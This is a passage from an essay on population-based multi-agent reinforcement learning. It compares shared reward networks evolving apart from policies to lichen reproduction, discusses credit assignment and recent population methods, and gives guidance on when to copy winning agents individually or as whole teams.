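Lichens, which are partnerships between fungi and algae or bacteria, are a closer comparison. Godfrey-Smith describes two ways they reproduce. Some release packages containing both partners, much as the capture-the-flag system copies a policy with its reward. In others, the fungus releases spores alone, which have to meet suitable algae before they can form a new lichen. A shared reward network is likewise passed on without its policies and has to work with new ones. Wang and colleagues compare it to a cultural norm, which can spread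 because the groups that hold it succeed, whatever happens to particular members.

Reward networks and policies evolve in separate populations so that each reward network meets many policies and has to be useful to all of them. A reward network that always accompanied the same policies might work only with those. The separation also lets evolution search for good rewards and good learning settings independently.

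But changing partners makes it harder to credit a reward network for what it teaches. Most of what a policy has learned by the start of a game comes from earlier games under other reward networks. If one network teaches a policy to clean the river, networks paired with that policy later also benefit. Teaching is therefore partly a public good among reward networks. Cooperation evolved anyway, so a network's effect on its own games was probably large enough for selection to act on. It may have had this effect because each policy received its latest internal reward as an input, which let the network influence behaviour before any learning took place. Wang and colleagues didn't test how much this mattered.

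### Recent population methods

Several population methods from 2026 copy something smaller than a team. Xu and colleagues' method copies single language models. When it only changes a model's hyperparameters, it creates variation but copies nothing, so this step isn't selection by itself. The step does weaken the link between hyperparameters and weights, because it tries new hyperparameters without bringing in another model's weights.

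The users in Willis and colleagues' simulation copy one another's choices, but not the groups in which those choices did well. The teams in *EVOCHAMBER* are also temporary. Chaturvedi and colleagues' system is closer to the shared reward networks, because selection between groups acts on what the members share.

*EvoRL*, a 2025 survey, describes a memory shared between agents. A reinforcement learner can use this memory to learn from the experience of agents that leave no copies. Behaviour can then spread without being inherited, and a family tree of checkpoints would not show where the behaviour came from.

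### What to copy when a team wins

These labels matter in practice, even though the code does the same thing whatever we call its parts. When a team wins, a designer has to decide what to copy, and the right decision depends on which unit the advantage belongs to.

To decide whether to copy agents separately or as a team, a designer can split up a winning team and give each member several new partners. If the members keep winning, the advantage lies in their individual skills, and the designer can copy them separately without also copying weak teammates. If they win only together, as the attacker and defender do, copying them separately loses the advantage. The designer should then copy the whole team, provided that its members will also work together after training. Agents that will have to work with strangers need training with changing partners, even if some fixed team would score higher.

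Copying whole teams also leaves the algorithm fewer candidates to compare. Thirty agents make 15 fixed pairs but only six fixed teams of five. Copying individuals instead makes little difference when teammates are clones, because a copy of any member contains everything needed to rebuild the team.
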